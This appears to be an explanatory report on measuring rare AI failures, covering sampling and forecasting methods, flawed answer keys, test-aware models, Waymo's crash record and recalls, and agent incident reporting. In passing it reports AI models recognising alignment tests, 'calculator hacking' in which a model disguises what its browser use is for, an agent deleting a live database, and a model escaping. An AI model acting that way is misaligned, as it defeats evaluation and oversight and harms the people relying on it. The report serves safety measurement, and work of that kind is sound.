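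Kim, Gu and colleagues tested models on variations of school mathematics problems, with the names and numbers changed. Failures were concentrated on very few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of an OpenAI model's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Their program found such patterns automatically and reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

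The same idea works when the rare event is an unusual answer to an ordinary-looking question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely answer, and 74% harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

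Importance sampling gives too low an estimate when the trials miss a type of failure, and the results do not show that anything is missing. In the example, this would happen if the model also failed on one rare surname that the tester's 2,000 trials did not include.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Developers may also want to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it never gives one in the test. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores. The line relates the riskiest query's score to the logarithm of the number of queries, so they can extend it to predict that score for a much larger number of queries.

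In practice, this means that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁴ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
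|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

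A factor of ten is a large error, but a forecast that far off can still distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. The bigger limitation is that Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Extrapolating to that scale assumes that no new type of failure appears beyond the tested range.

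### Looking inside the model

Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, which may be impossible to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with a cryptographic hash, a program that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to calculate because all outputs are about equally likely. Similarly, knowing how a model works might let researchers estimate the chance of a failure they have never seen.

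Wu and Hilton tried this on very small language models, with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be a model's top choice, given random text. To establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, they ran each model about 4 billion times on each type of text. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

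The main internal method records the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs can give about 4 billion artificial examples. The estimate is the share of these examples that would produce the target word. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

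Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to make the estimates too high for rare events, while importance sampling often returns zero. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance is six one-in-ten chances in a row. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target word, varies them and repeats. It had less bias than the older internal method, but the older one scored better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. These models also had at most four layers.

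Others have applied step-by-step methods to larger models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to identify partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event, and devotes more of its samples to them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to a model's internals. It uses as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. The prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that the results don't predict how often the problem occurs in real use. A catastrophic failure by an agent would probably involve a long series of actions, which is much harder to define and detect than a single word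 or an overlong answer.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of these methods depend on recognizing failures, which becomes harder as systems improve. If an answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of about 1%. Once a system errs less often than the key, most of its apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

Faults in physics tests have already been mistaken for errors by AI models. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Graders had first marked several of its correct answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts investigated 98 questions that a model had apparently failed on a well-known exam. They blamed the model for 8 failures, the grading for 4 and the exam for 86. They also found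 faults in 30 of the 50 questions on another physics test. After they corrected it, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61% to 87%.

The problem also affects tests of everyday work, such as τ-bench, where 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty.

Experts can correct an answer key by rechecking the answers it marks wrong. But they will miss any mistake that the system and the key share, so the corrected error rate will tend to be too low. They also have to be able to tell whether the system or the key is right. A physicist can spend a day checking a disputed calculation, but for some of a superintelligence's work, there may be nobody who can settle the dispute. Checking answers mechanically, as Lean does with proofs, avoids this problem only where people can state precisely what a correct answer is.

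### Systems that recognize a test

Test results also mislead if a system behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This makes its good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of how it would behave in deployment, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

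In the worst case, a system behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, so only the tests it fails to recognize provide information. If it recognizes 99% of them, only 30 of 3,000 clean tests count, and the rule of three puts its error rate in real use below 10% instead of below 0.1%. If it recognizes every test, clean tests can't put any limit on that error rate, however many there are.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognizable OpenAI's tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. For every type of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to give the tests away.

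One proposal is to make tests out of real conversations. The developer takes a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original run. For OpenAI's coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of those outside systems. When the imitating model had enough information, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. A more capable system might notice differences that today's models miss.

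### When use differs from testing

Using real conversations also makes the mix of tasks more realistic. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across several models, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But many frequencies hardly changed, and overall the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

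The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, a model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. Catching rarer failures would require more data. A catastrophe that happened once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

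A change in what people ask for can also make an estimate wrong. If no kind of input is more than M times as common in use as in testing, then

error rate in use ≤ M × error rate in testing

If no input is more than 10 times as common in use as in testing, a system that makes one error per million test cases makes at most one per 100,000 in use. But an attacker can make a rare input as common as they like, as opponents of the Go program KataGo did with rings of stones, so there may be no useful limit on this ratio. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without any intent to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

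People would probably give a superintelligence work that no earlier system could do, so archives of old conversations would contain no examples of it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A developer could release such a system in stages and measure its errors on the new work, as Utah is doing with Nolla's prescriptions. But those errors would affect real people while the developer gathered evidence, which is easier to justify for acne treatments than for work where mistakes can't be undone.

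## Error records of deployed autonomous systems

Once a system is in use, people can count its errors instead of forecasting them. Driverless cars have the best error records, because US companies must report their crashes and the results can be compared with those of human drivers. The records for AI agents are much less complete.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in US cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

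| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash numbers here are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human figures as exact. The 95% reduction is the least certain of the three because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

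The reductions have hardly changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the figure is now 93%.

Rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Other drivers probably cause many of the rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo's comparison includes every crash, regardless of fault.

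### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as bad as the human drivers if it were compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

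Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

Teoh and colleagues avoided this adjustment by reading the description of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin,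 where Waymo had driven few miles. The San Francisco result may look worse partly because the study compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter parts. The study was independent, but it relied on mileage from Waymo and on crash descriptions written by the operators.

Many driverless cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 14% of those crashes, compared with 44% of driverless crashes with passengers and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

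Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports this. A rough calculation also suggests that empty cars can't explain most of the difference. If every car had carried passengers and the share of crashes with injuries had risen as Jang's figures imply, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% fewer than human drivers. Also dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes would leave a reduction of 59%. The calculation assumes that trips with and without passengers are otherwise alike, which Jang warns may not be true.

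Using tows to measure severity can make driverless cars look worse than they are. Crash researchers often treat a tow as a sign of serious damage, but a taxi company may tow a car only because it can't drive itself any further. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as serious, reversing accidents seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No serious reversing accidents remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

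The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. It is the right standard for judging whether Waymo reduces crashes on today's roads, but a low one for judging whether a machine drives as well as a careful person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars and found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

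The results also can't be generalised to all driverless cars, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. A comparison based only on the company with the longest record leaves out programmes that closed after serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

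### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national average rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Showing that Waymo's rate is no higher than that average would take 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than it has driven. With one death over its current distance, its true rate could still be about 60% above the average. A proper comparison would also need a local benchmark, since the national figure includes freeways and country roads.

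Combining deaths with serious injuries produces a result sooner, but a total of three crashes is too few to show whether deaths fell as much as injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal the kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

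### The same fault in every car

A fleet can have a low average error rate even when every car shares a fault. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. As a result, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software treated the car as being in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, estimates that all 3,067 cars had the fault. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo had updated every car by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

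Updating a whole fleet in under two weeks is an advantage over retraining thousands of human drivers, provided the update works. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating whether this update failed. Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Autonomous cars made similar errors at closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. These were common-cause failures, because cars with the same software made the same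 mistake when they met the same kind of closure. Independent errors would have been spread over many days.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars and resumed freeway trips in late June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but by the end of November it had no final remedy.

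These lane closures did not affect the crash comparison, because they caused no collisions and the comparison excludes freeways. Even if a faulty update caused ten serious crashes in one day, Waymo's total would rise from 3 to 13, still 78% below the human figure of 58. A regulator who looked only at the average might see no reason to act, although the same update could cause ten more serious crashes the next day.

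It is therefore necessary to monitor near misses as well as crashes. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault after noticing that such violations had become more frequent, before anyone was hurt. The crash comparison combines all versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about the newest one. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and does not treat the comparison as proof.

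### When people and software err together

Even a well-recorded error can be hard to attribute. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

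The fault may lie with the worker, who gave the wrong answer, or with the software, which had stopped correctly but then acted on an answer that the bus's lights and stop arms contradicted. It may also lie with the designers, who let the software act on one person's reply alone. The agency had not determined the probable cause when it published this account.

It made no difference to the children at the bus stop which part of the system was wrong, so a record of the driving service's reliability should count the case as one error by the whole service, including its remote workers. But to prevent the next error, investigators need to know what the worker could see and how the software used the worker's answer, which a record of only "human error" or "AI error" leaves out.

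### Agent incidents without a count of uses

AI agents have no public record of use comparable to Waymo's mileage. Replit's assistant deleted a live database in 2025, but that incident doesn't establish how often such mistakes happen. One deletion in 10,000 sessions with access to live data would be alarming, while one in 100 million might be better than human programmers manage. Judging the agents' safety on this point would require both the number of sessions and the rate at which people make the same mistake.

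The agent incidents of 2026 have the same limitation. OpenAI changed its safeguards after its model escaped in September, but estimating how often such escapes happen would require counting comparable training runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by Rabanser, Kapoor and others, recommends a system like aviation's for collecting anonymous incident reports in a standard form. Such reports could reveal causes common to several companies. The submission also says that unsupervised agents in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming the higher figure would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A widely used agent could complete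 that many quickly, so the difficulty would be recognizing and recording every failure.

### What incident databases can show

A database of incidents is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and detailed reports can help engineers find its cause, but the number of incidents listed is poor evidence of a trend. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents in one year and 300 in the next. If people used the systems ten times as much in the second year, recorded incidents per use fell by 70%. And if the database captured one incident in 20 in the first year and one in five in the second, the true number of incidents fell from 2,000 to 1,500.

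*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such records can't rank systems unless they also cover how much people use each system, under what conditions, and how each company detects and reports failures. A developer that monitors its systems thoroughly may look worse than one that misses most of its failures.

Crash reports for driverless cars need extensive filtering before they can be used to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve automated driving left 736 with usable descriptions. They judged about 160 of these serious enough for a person to report to the police, so using the raw number of records would have overstated such crashes roughly tenfold. The regulator also raised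 the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

The descriptions can mislead, since the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognized this in only 7. An AI company describing its own agent's failures might also, without lying, leave out the most important details.

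### What a reporting duty could add for AI agents

A legal duty to report AI incidents would make the record less dependent on publicity and on what companies choose to disclose. If the duty covered only incidents, though, people could study individual failures but not calculate how often they happen, as with driverless cars whose operators publish no mileage. Companies would also have to report something like the number of tasks their agents performed, separated by type and by how much access the agent had.

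The threshold for reporting also matters, because a duty limited to catastrophes would produce few reports, and several years without a catastrophe could reflect either safe systems or luck. The school bus and freeway cases caused no physical harm but revealed faults across the whole fleet. For agents, comparable near misses might include a deletion that a backup reversed or a forbidden payment that a bank blocked.

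Even complete reports would not make agents' error rates as easy to measure as those of cars. A mile on a city street is a fairly consistent unit, and police records show how often people crash over the same distance. An hour of an agent's work might involve correcting a spreadsheet or changing a hospital's software. OpenAI's estimates of how many research tasks its agents complete are a useful start, but they measure success rather than harm. There is also no human error rate to compare with for work that no person can do.

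A good record applies only to the conditions in which a system earned it. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets when they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. Regulators could bar the cars from freeways and still allow them on the streets where they had done well. To impose a similar limit on a superintelligence, its owners would first need to know which conditions its good record covered.
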